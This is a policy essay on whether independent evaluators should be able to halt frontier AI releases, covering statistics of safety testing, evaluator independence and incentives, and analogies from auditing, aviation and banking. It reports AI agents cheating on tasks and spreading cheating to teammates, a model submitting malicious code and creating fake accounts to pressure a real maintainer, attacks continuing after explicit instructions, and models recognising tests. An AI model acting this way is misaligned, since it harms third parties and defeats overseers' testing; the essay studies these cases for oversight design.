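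For larger numbers of clean runs, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of runs. Lowering it to one failure in a million would take about three million clean runs. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses would pass the 300-run test 97 percent of the time, but would fail about 100 times in a million uses. That rate might be tolerable if the failure is a wrong date in a summary, but not if it is an attack on a hospital's computers.

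The calculation also assumes that each run provides new information. But evaluators often repeat scenarios, and a model that behaves well once in a scenario will probably do so again. If the 300 runs consist of 25 scenarios repeated 12 times each, and the scenario completely determines the outcome, the evaluator has only 25 observations and the upper bound is 11 percent.

An average can hide frequent cheating in one scenario. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan measures how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) cheat in 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra's average was 0.8 percent. A model could get that score by cheating very rarely in every scenario, or by cheating a fifth of the time in one and never in the others. The second pattern would matter much more to a customer whose work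 resembled that one scenario.

Agents that work together can also lead each other to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. A company that tests agents one at a time may therefore badly underestimate how often they will cheat in teams.

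### How big a difference would justify a stop?

An evaluator can also compare a new model with the one it would replace. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, has enough data to show how this might work. In the tests it covers, a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or broke its rules to reach the goal.

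The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the cheating rates, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model. The table adds 95 percent confidence intervals, which show the range of true rates reasonably compatible with each result if the runs were independent.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Rate | 95% interval |
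|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 of 475 | 14.1% | 11.3–17.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 of 475 | 11.4% | 8.8–14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 of 475 | 12.6% | 9.9–15.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 of 475 | 9.1% | 6.8–12.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 of 475 | 7.8% | 5.7–10.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in six more runs than GPT-5.5, a rise of 1.3 percentage points. The 95 percent interval for the change runs from a fall of 2.9 points to a rise of 5.4, so an evaluator could not use this result to argue that the newer model was worse. Sol would have had to cheat in about 75 runs for the rise to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and in about 87 to meet the three-standard-error rule that some trial committees use.

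These are also minimum rates, because AISI relied on an automated monitor that may have missed some cheating. The U.S. standards agency NIST gives a similar warning about its own counts of cheating. If the monitor misses more of one model's cheating than another's, even a statistically significant difference between their rates could be misleading.

Comparing a new model with the previous one can also set too low a standard. GPT-5.5 cheated in about one run in nine. A successor that cheats as often is no worse, but it may still be unfit for some jobs. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheats, and thinks the details of training matter more. Evaluators therefore have to test each new version rather than extrapolate from the last one.

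Another AISI test that month made a much stronger case for a stop. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times across several models, with internet access on and some safety filters off. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43 runs, which leaves one case in 79 runs of the other models.

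That is 21 percent against about 1 percent. With only 43 runs, the true rate for Mythos 5 could be anywhere from 11 to 35 percent, but a split this lopsided would occur by chance only about three times in 10,000. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code.

Anthropic could reply that customers would not use the model under those conditions, and AISI agrees that the test did not reflect public use. That would be a good reason to repeat the test with the normal safeguards on, but not to release the model before doing so.

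### When a test differs from real use

Estimates of how often a model fails depend heavily on which transcripts people search. After several Claude models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found four incidents of this severity, or one in 120 million transcripts. But all four happened in cybersecurity tests from the same outside partner, where a mistake had left the models connected to the internet. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access found three of the four, or one in 47,000.

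Based on either figure, no one would have expected nine cases in 43 runs. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model had little opportunity to attack anyone, so those transcripts provide little evidence about what it would do if it had one.

Tests that only ask a model direct questions can also miss harmful behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the AISI incident in a simulation. Models on long tasks work from a summary of what they have done so far, and the researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Six of the seven models often continued the attack in situations where, when asked separately, they said it would harm real people.

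The researchers then added a section to the summary that told Mythos 5 not to attack. It still attacked in three of 25 runs. The 95 percent interval is wide, from about 4 to 30 percent, but even 4 percent would be far too high for a model that has just been explicitly told not to attack, so an evaluator would not need hundreds more runs to argue for a stop.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which can make a clean result weaker evidence than it appears. A bad result still deserves attention. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning, because Mythos 5 had described real people as simulated.

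Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and that the tests would expose it 80 percent of the time. A clean result lowers that chance to about 2 percent. If the model recognises half the tests and behaves well in them, the tests would expose the tendency only 40 percent of the time, and a clean result lowers the chance only to about 6 percent. If releasing a dangerous model would do 24 times as much harm as stopping a safe one, the evaluator should stop the release when the chance is above 4 percent. The decision then depends on how often the model recognised the tests, which may be hard to establish.

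AISI found no spontaneous attempts by Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7 to sabotage safety research, but said this was not enough to conclude that models would never do so in real conditions. More realistic tests can help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) described a way to produce test runs that none of the models tested could reliably distinguish from real use. That was in April 2026, and newer models may be better at telling the two apart.

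### Review time and the pace of releases

AISI noticed the Mythos 5 incident on 28 July and published its investigation twelve weeks later, on 23 October. By then it was testing a successor, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also asked METR to review the four earlier incidents independently. Anthropic says that agreement will initially run for eight weeks and can be extended. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in at most about two months, and shelved a version in between.

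Both reviews deal with unusually serious incidents, so they probably take longer than a routine check before release. But routine testing is also slow. AISI's cheating study covered 2,375 runs, which would take one full-time reviewer about 30 weeks to read at half an hour each. An automated monitor is much faster, but people still have to check for its mistakes. AISI warns that pressure to keep up with releases may leave outside evaluators too little time for this work.

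A short review can miss behaviour that takes time to appear. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting more of its staff use it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use.

Outside evaluators' results can also come out after a launch. OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 system card on 17 November. Two weeks later, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that both models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network with their cyber safeguards off. AISI may have told OpenAI sooner, but the public could not consider the result before the release.

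Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing two numbers for every new generation of model: the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release, and the time an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents it has fixed in advance. The review would cover the model's new abilities, any tasks people should stop trusting it with, and behaviour nobody can yet explain. The company would also commit beforehand to a rule for what reviewers must finish before the next major step.

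Rosenbacke and colleagues are concerned about "review debt", which builds up when a company moves on to the next model before anyone has resolved important questions about the last one. They don't claim that a review must be quicker than training. At OpenAI, engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised communication and internet access in May 2026, but the company did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

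Publishing the two numbers would take little effort, and a company could start without waiting for its rivals. But the interval between releases may be more revealing than the time taken to build one model, because companies can develop several at once. Suppose each model takes six months to build, a new one comes out every eight weeks, and a review takes twelve weeks. The review is shorter than the building time, but a single team would finish only four reviews in the time the company took to release six models. Companies can also make the numbers look better by starting to count the building time late or by narrowing the review. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore have an independent supervisor measure both times.

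### Fixed triggers or expert judgement

The best argument for a fixed trigger is that people can agree on it before they know which model it will stop or how much the stop will cost. A junior evaluator can then point to a number instead of having to persuade an executive the day before a launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare such triggers to those of stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices cross a preset level. Stopping boundaries in clinical trials have the same advantage.

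Expert judgement is better at dealing with failures that nobody anticipated. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra largely over deception, which its capability thresholds did not cover. In another case, AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible cyber task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. A trigger based on the rate of cheating over hundreds of runs might not have been set off by this, but an expert would want to know about it immediately. Experts can also dismiss a false alarm. Astra's cheating over 20 games with a chess engine would have exceeded almost any numerical limit, although the wording of the test may have caused much of the problem.

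Fixed rules still leave room for judgement. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that such rules "relocate" discretion to the people who define the trigger, measure the result and verify it. A trigger also offers little protection if the company can rewrite it after a bad result.

It makes sense for a fixed trigger to start a short pause and for experts to decide what happens next. A short pause does relatively little harm, so some false alarms are acceptable. For example, a company could pause a release if cheating rose by three standard errors from the previous version, or if a model attacked a real person even once. Evaluators would then check whether the test was sound and repeat it with the normal safeguards on. On AISI's figures, the small rise in cheating from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol would not have triggered a pause, but Mythos 5's first attack on a real person would have. AISI's incident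 report also describes unsanctioned actions by Sol, so the second condition might have triggered a pause for that model too.

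## How would a stop power change the behaviour of evaluators and companies?

An evaluator with the power to stop a release would respond to how using that power affects them personally, which can differ widely from how it affects the public. The company would adjust too, perhaps by telling the evaluator less. Nobody has tested this on AI developers. The closest experiment involved pollution auditors in India, who became far more honest when the factories they inspected no longer chose and paid them.

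### Who loses what

Suppose, for illustration, that stopping a release costs *D* = $200 million, mostly in lost revenue, and that the release would cause harm of *H* = $10 billion with probability *p*. Stopping is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than *D*, or

*p* > *D* / *H* = 2 percent.

This is the same rule as *F* / (*F* + *M*), with *D* as the loss from a false stop and *H* − *D* as the extra loss from a missed stop.

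A company rarely pays for all the harm it causes. Some victims never sue, others can't prove what hurt them, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt the company before it had compensated everyone. Suppose stopping a release would cost the company $200 million, and a disaster would cause $10 billion in harm. If the company expects to pay for a tenth of that harm, it stops only when the risk of disaster is above 20 percent. At a 10 percent risk, the expected harm is $1 billion, five times the cost of stopping, but the company's share is only $100 million, so it goes ahead.

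The evaluator does not bear the losses from a false stop or a missed stop, but may be blamed for either. If a false stop brings blame *b* and a missed stop brings blame *B*, an evaluator who cares only about blame will stop a release when *p*, the probability that it should be stopped, is above *b* / (*b* + *B*).

| Who decides | Chance of harm that justifies a stop |
|---|---|
| Someone who counts all the harm | Above 2% |
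| A company that bears a tenth of it | Above 20% |
| An evaluator blamed equally for both errors | Above 50% |
| An evaluator blamed only for missed stops | Any chance at all |
| An evaluator blamed only for false stops | None, short of certainty |

An evaluator would stop a release at a 2 percent chance of disaster only if a missed stop hurt them 49 times as much as a false one. If people traced only half of all disasters back to the release, a missed stop would have to hurt 98 times as much. An ordinary workplace probably punishes false stops more than missed ones, because the lost revenue is easier to see. An evaluator there may leave the power unused, as workers on Black Elk's oil platform did when they feared for their jobs. After a public disaster, the same evaluator might stop every release.

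Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise both dangers. They warn that people with too much personal exposure choose the decision that is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. They would judge decision-makers on whether they disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing, rather than on the outcome. This seems right for evaluators, since even a well-judged stop at a 2 percent risk would prove unnecessary 49 times in 50.

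### Formal and real authority

A person with the right to decide often follows the advice of someone better informed. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a boss and a subordinate each put effort into finding out which project is best. The boss overrules the subordinate when both have informed views and disagree. A boss who has learned nothing accepts the subordinate's proposal if their interests are close enough.

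An AI executive who normally accepts the evaluators' advice gives them some real authority. Suppose the evaluators reach a firm view on 80 percent of models and the executive independently studies a quarter of them. The evaluators' view settles 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 percent, of the decisions. If the executive studied half of the models, the evaluators' view would settle 40 percent. The evaluators would also have less reason to investigate thoroughly, because the executive would overrule them more often.

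Evaluators with a veto have more reason to look for problems because they know that executives can't overrule them. But Aghion and Tirole also point out that a boss who delegates authority loses control when the subordinate's interests differ, and has less reason to become informed. An executive who can't overturn a stop might leave the safety questions to the evaluators.

Formal authority gives an evaluator much less power if it depends on the company for information. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. Even if METR had been able to veto the release, Anthropic would have kept much of the real authority because it supplied most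 of the evidence.

The developer may also become less candid. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Wouter Dessein, 2002) compares letting an informed person decide with deciding after asking that person for advice. Suppose a model needs safeguards at some level from 0 to 100, every level is equally likely to be right, and only the developer knows the right one. The developer always wants a level 10 points lower than the evaluator would want.

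If the evaluator decides, the developer can't report the right level and be believed. The evaluator would expect an understatement and add 10 points, so the developer would understate by more. The developer can credibly convey only whether the level is low (below 70) or high (above 70). The evaluator then chooses 35 or 85 and misses the right level by 14.5 points on average. If the developer had decided alone, the safeguards would have been only 10 points too low.

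The answer changes when the developer's and evaluator's interests are further apart. With a gap of 30 points, nothing the developer reports is credible, so the evaluator chooses 50 and misses by 25 points on average. That is better than letting the developer choose, which would always set the level 30 points too low.

Dessein also considered a veto over the informed person's proposals. He found that keeping a veto usually leaves its holder worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. The proposer starts choosing proposals that will avoid a veto, so they reveal less about what the proposer knows.

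In the illustration above, an AI company and the public agree about most models. Both would release a model with a 1 percent risk and stop one with a 30 percent risk. They disagree about models with a risk between 2 and 20 percent, and a veto is valuable for these if the evaluator can recognise them. Dessein's decision-maker has no source of information besides the informed party, whereas evaluators can run tests, read internal records and talk to staff. The better their independent access, the less a company gains by withholding information.

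### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories have to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The factories used to choose their auditors and pay them directly, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator for two years to test a different arrangement. They randomly split 473 factories into two groups of roughly equal size. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

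The old system was badly corrupted. Auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a standard. Some auditing firms worked under both systems simultaneously and were more honest under the new one, so the selection of better auditors does not fully explain the difference.

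The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. The auditors reported to a regulator that could close factories, but they could not close one themselves.

This is strong evidence that auditors respond to who chooses, pays and checks them. It doesn't show that a central fund would be enough without the other changes, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. Smoke is also easier to measure than the risk from an AI model, because a second engineer can test the same chimney, while two evaluators may read the same transcripts and honestly disagree.

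### Who pays AI evaluators, and who can dismiss them

METR is already more financially independent of the companies it evaluates than Gujarat's old auditors were of the firms they audited. Its money comes from donations, mostly from foundations and wealthy individuals, and a small income from a contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. It does accept large amounts of free tokens, the units in which companies sell use of their models.

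The company still decides whether to give METR access. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest testing independence by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. METR passes on pay but fails on dismissal, because Anthropic can end METR's access even though it can't dismiss its staff. Rosenbacke and colleagues would pay evaluators from an independently administered fund that all participating companies contribute to. Three of the four disclose an interest, since they work on tools for reviewing decisions. Their fund resembles Gujarat's central pool, but Gujarat's random assignment of auditors would be harder to copy because few organisations can assess a frontier model.

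Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic to restrain it. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with staff from AI labs. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would bar many of METR's staff from auditing Anthropic, and calls the free tokens a form of payment worth millions of dollars.

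The essay also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at RAND, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, had funded that programme. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving intended the money for METR but admits there is no proof. This is the weakest part of the case. The social ties are better documented. They are also harder to remove, because people who understand frontier models tend to know one another.

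METR's size is another problem. It had about 35 employees when Gyges wrote, compared with thousands at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for METR's November study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. That was enough for about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data, but a team that had to clear every release would need to be much larger.

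METR's published policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally, and argues that they can vouch for evidence too sensitive to publish. But METR needs Anthropic's models, records and staff to do the work, so some operational dependence is unavoidable. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, worried that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature because the science has no settled method for measuring the risk of losing control of AI.

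The best evidence for METR's independence is its public criticism of Anthropic's risk report in May. An evaluator beholden to Anthropic would have been unlikely to publish it. METR also published an updated review covering changes it expected Anthropic to make. But the criticism was of a document, and nobody knows how METR would behave if a critical finding could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars.

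Formal rules on conflicts also have gaps. AEF-1, a standard published by a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, includes a question about whether evaluation staff are working for the developer or a direct competitor at the time. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that this misses recent jobs and pending offers. One member of METR's November team was discussing a job with Anthropic during the assessment. METR disclosed the talks, but the correct answer to the AEF-1 question was still "No". By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks about competing interests from the previous four years.

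Such gaps would matter more if evaluators could stop releases. An evaluator who hopes to join the company has a reason to avoid a costly stop, even if nobody mentions a job. Ties to a rival could give an evaluator a reason to order one. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI made Goodfire one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. Bak-Coleman points out that the public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control over the firm. But if Goodfire could stop an OpenAI release, even a small Anthropic stake would make its decisions look suspect.

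### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation.

OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not give details or connect the dismissals with METR.

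Korbak, however, said OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni defended their conduct in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. They wrote that the company had been developing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. They said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it and had kept his managers informed. Wang's case involved an executive's email account, which OpenAI had let her use for recruiting. She said she had asked for the access to end, later opened a sensitive message by accident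 and reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's models to The Information.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI has published neither the policies nor the evidence. A company needs to control sensitive information, and it will be reluctant to host evaluators if its own staff share more than they are allowed to. But if other employees believe Korbak, they may tell evaluators as little as possible, much as reprisals against a few diplomats made others wary of the Dissent Channel. Even if OpenAI is right, employees could become more guarded if they don't know what the three did wrong. The letter asks OpenAI to spell out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help whichever side is right.

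The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or narrow its work with METR. OpenAI did not end the work, and it named METR as an embedded assessor the following month. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI narrowed the work, because the public can't compare the new scope with what METR would otherwise have had.

### Would developers rely on the gate?

Developers might take less care if they expected an evaluator to catch their mistakes. At Daihatsu, staff outside the test departments assumed that every car would pass.

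The earlier figures show when this could happen. Suppose extra care would cut the chance of a disastrous fault from 10 percent to 4 percent. Without an evaluator, a fault costs the company $1 billion, its tenth of the harm, so cutting the risk by 6 percentage points is worth $60 million. If an evaluator catches 80 percent of faults, and a caught fault costs the company only the $200 million stop, the average cost of a fault falls to $360 million and the extra care is worth about $22 million. A company that would have paid $40 million for that care without an evaluator would no longer do so.

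The public is still safer in this example. The careless company builds a dangerous model 10 percent of the time, but the evaluator misses only a fifth of those, so the risk of disaster is 2 percent instead of 4. If the evaluator caught only half, the company would still skip the extra care and the risk would rise to 5 percent, so a stop power can increase the risk if the evaluator misses too many dangerous models.

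The effect reverses when the company would lose more from a stop than from its share of the disaster. That may be why Gujarat's factories became cleaner under honest auditors. Their owners bore little of the harm from the smoke but had a lot to lose if the regulator acted. An AI company that expects to escape most of the blame for a disaster should likewise become more careful when evaluators can stop its releases, while one that expects to lose heavily from a disaster might become less careful.

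### Would companies share less?

At present a company can show an evaluator damaging evidence without risking a forced delay. With a stop power, the evaluator could use the same evidence to block a launch, so Dessein's reasoning suggests that the company would be more guarded about sharing it.

Companies already have a lot of control over what evaluators see and publish. METR drafted the summary of its Mythos 5.1 assessment, but Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the text. Of the 15 model evaluations listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR carried out 12 in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR can do some testing of closed models after release, but it needs the company's cooperation to test them earlier.

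So far, though, METR has not lost its access to Anthropic by criticizing the company. Five months after METR's critical review in May, Anthropic gave it employee-like access. This may be because Anthropic can tolerate the embarrassment of a bad review. The episode is weak evidence of what would happen after an evaluator stopped a release.

A rule like the FDA's, which treats missing information as grounds for a stop, would discourage companies from staying silent. A company could still hide a fault that the evaluator didn't know to ask about, so the rule would work best if evaluators also had direct access to staff and records.

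### Would rivals gain from a delay?

Competition widens the disagreement that a stop power is meant to settle. A company that stops alone may lose customers to one that does not, and some of that loss matters only to the company. If half of the $200 million is revenue that moves to a rival with an equally useful model, the public loses only $100 million, and its threshold falls to 1 percent while the company's remains at 20 percent.

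Rivals can also make a stop less useful. If customers switch to a model that carries half the risk, the stop prevents $5 billion of harm instead of $10 billion, and the public's threshold goes back up to 2 percent. This matters most for dangers common to all leading models, such as help with cyberattacks, and less for a fault specific to one model, like the deception that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra.

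Long delays are especially expensive for companies that have promised to buy computing power years ahead. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic's agreements in the eleven months to August 2026 were worth up to $517 billion. They expect the first company to accept binding stops to be at a disadvantage if no other company is bound, so they would bring such stops into force only after a set number of developers had signed up. A shared rule should make each stop less damaging to the company stopped, because a rival would know that its next model could face the same delay.

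A stop power would burden small developers more than large ones, which can spread the cost of reviews over more revenue. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that shared services for small developers would narrow this gap but not close it.

The events of 2026 suggest that companies can sometimes pause despite competition. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while its rivals kept selling their models, and Cotra notes that Anthropic has also reported slowing part of its training to improve safety. But both companies acted voluntarily, and no one has published figures on how many customers OpenAI lost before it released the repaired model. It is therefore still unclear how much a longer stop, imposed from outside, would help its competitors.

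## How can a stop power be misused, captured or avoided?

People who hold a stop power can use it for their own gain, regulators can fail to use it, and companies can arrange their work so that it never applies. There are already examples of avoidance by AI developers. No AI evaluator has held a binding stop power, so the evidence on misuse comes from other fields.

### The committee chair who leaked trial results

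Sidney Gilman, a neurologist at the University of Michigan, chaired the safety monitoring committee for a trial of bapineuzumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Elan and Wyeth were developing. He also advised investors for about $1,000 an hour through a firm that connects them with experts. One of them was Mathew Martoma, a portfolio manager at CR Intrinsic, part of the hedge fund group SAC Capital. Gilman told Martoma what the committee was learning about the drug's safety. The federal appeals court that later upheld Martoma's conviction counted about 43 consultations between them.

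In July 2008, the companies chose Gilman to present the trial's results at a conference and gave him the unblinded data. Twelve days before the presentation, he told Martoma that the results were disappointing. In its 2012 complaint, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates U.S. financial markets, alleged that hedge funds in the group then sold more than $960 million in Elan and Wyeth securities in just over a week. It put their profits and avoided losses at about $276 million.

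A jury convicted Martoma in 2014, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison. CR Intrinsic agreed to pay more than $600 million to settle the regulator's case. Gilman cooperated with prosecutors, who agreed not to charge him, and he agreed to repay about $234,000, including interest.

Gilman sold the knowledge that came with his position rather than misusing his power to recommend a stop. An AI evaluator could have equally valuable knowledge. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Anthropic is preparing to list its shares, and Not For Private Gain cites reports that OpenAI plans to do so in 2027 or sooner. Once the companies are listed, anyone who learns early that a major release will be delayed could trade on that information.

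Companies could bar evaluators from trading in AI-related shares and from advising investors, and keep a log of who knows about a stop before it becomes public. These restrictions would rule out some of the few experts in the field and raise the pay needed to attract the others. A ban on all outside contact would go too far, because evaluators sometimes need to consult other specialists about a strange result.

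### What one unlimited veto can do

Under the *liberum veto*, a single deputy in the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth's parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. A deputy first used it to break up a session in 1652. Norman Davies, in *God's Playground* (1981), and other historians describe how powerful nobles and foreign governments got deputies to use it for them. After 1736, no session passed any laws for the rest of King Augustus III's reign, which ended in 1763. The veto made parliament easy to paralyse, though nobles' feuds and delaying tactics also wrecked sessions.

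If any one of 150 deputies can end a session, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of objecting, the session has only a 22 percent chance of avoiding being ended this way. If ten evaluators could each stop a release and had the same chance of objecting, about one release in ten would face a stop even if every model were safe.

An evaluator could also use a stop to get something unrelated to safety, such as a promotion, a research grant or a change in the company's political position. Others might stop a release to settle a quarrel or help a rival. These motives would be hard to prove, because an honest evaluator and a dishonest one could cite the same ambiguous test.

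The three older arrangements show little evidence of such behaviour. Toyota's managers feared that workers at NUMMI would pull the cord to rest, but the plant's productivity suggests that few did. Users of the Dissent Channel have leaked messages and sent off-topic complaints, but they could not hold up a policy to get their way. In clinical trials, the best-known abuse by a committee member is Gilman's. The Seattle Times reported in 2005 that it had found at least 26 cases of doctors leaking details of continuing drug research to investment firms, so others have faced the same temptation. Neither Gilman's case nor the newspaper's count shows how common such leaks are.

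This record is only mildly reassuring about a binding stop. A team leader can quickly clear a mistaken pull, and a trial's sponsor can reject a committee's advice, so a dishonest person gains little leverage from either. An evaluator who could hold up a $200 million launch would have much more leverage.

Requiring a second evaluator to agree would make abuse harder. But if each evaluator independently recognises 80 percent of real dangers, both will recognise only 64 percent, so the share missed rises from 20 to 36 percent. The company could also limit stops to a list of agreed dangers and require written reasons. But a list would leave out dangers nobody foresaw, such as the deception that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Time limits and a right of appeal would reduce the leverage without narrowing the grounds for a stop.

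### Boeing checked its own aircraft

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, although it had the power to refuse.

But the FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, as the law allowed. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that they told the agency.

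Candour was difficult for them because Boeing paid them and managed their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents reported possible undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee also found cases where FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts.

The FAA did not use its power even after the first crash. Its analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first, and the FAA grounded the MAX only after many other countries had done so.

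In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the FAA had formal authority, but Boeing had much of the real authority. An AI developer would be in Boeing's position if evaluators relied on its test scores. Evaluators can guard against this by running the most important tests with their own staff and talking directly to the people who built the model.

In March 2019, Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told a Senate subcommittee that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to take back all the work it had delegated to companies. When Congress reformed the system in 2020, it kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf and banned companies from interfering with their work. AI evaluators could likewise leave routine tests to the developer and repeat a sample of them, as the engineers in Gujarat did, though they might miss a fault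 outside the sample.

### Credit Suisse and the warnings that changed little

Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, supervised Credit Suisse closely. Its *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) reports 108 on-site inspections from 2018 to 2022. These led to 382 demands for action, 113 of them over risks that FINMA rated high or critical. FINMA also completed eleven enforcement proceedings against the bank from 2012 onward. It had the power to restrict a bank's business, bar managers from the industry, withdraw a bank's licence and order a bank to hold more capital.

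Despite this, the bank's scandals and losses continued, customers withdrew their money, and on 19 March 2023 the government announced an emergency takeover by UBS. A Swiss parliamentary commission of inquiry reported in December 2024 that the bank's directors and managers were mainly responsible. But it also criticised FINMA for a 2017 concession on capital rules that made the bank look stronger than it was, and found that its many interventions had too little effect.

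FINMA argued that it had reached the limits of its legal tools. It could not fine banks, and it asked for that power and for rules making named senior managers responsible for specific duties. These requests would also shift some blame from the regulator to the law, but the gap in its powers was real. Withdrawing the licence of a bank that size could have caused the panic FINMA wanted to prevent, so its strongest power was almost unusable. Its weaker powers allowed the bank to promise improvements and fall short.

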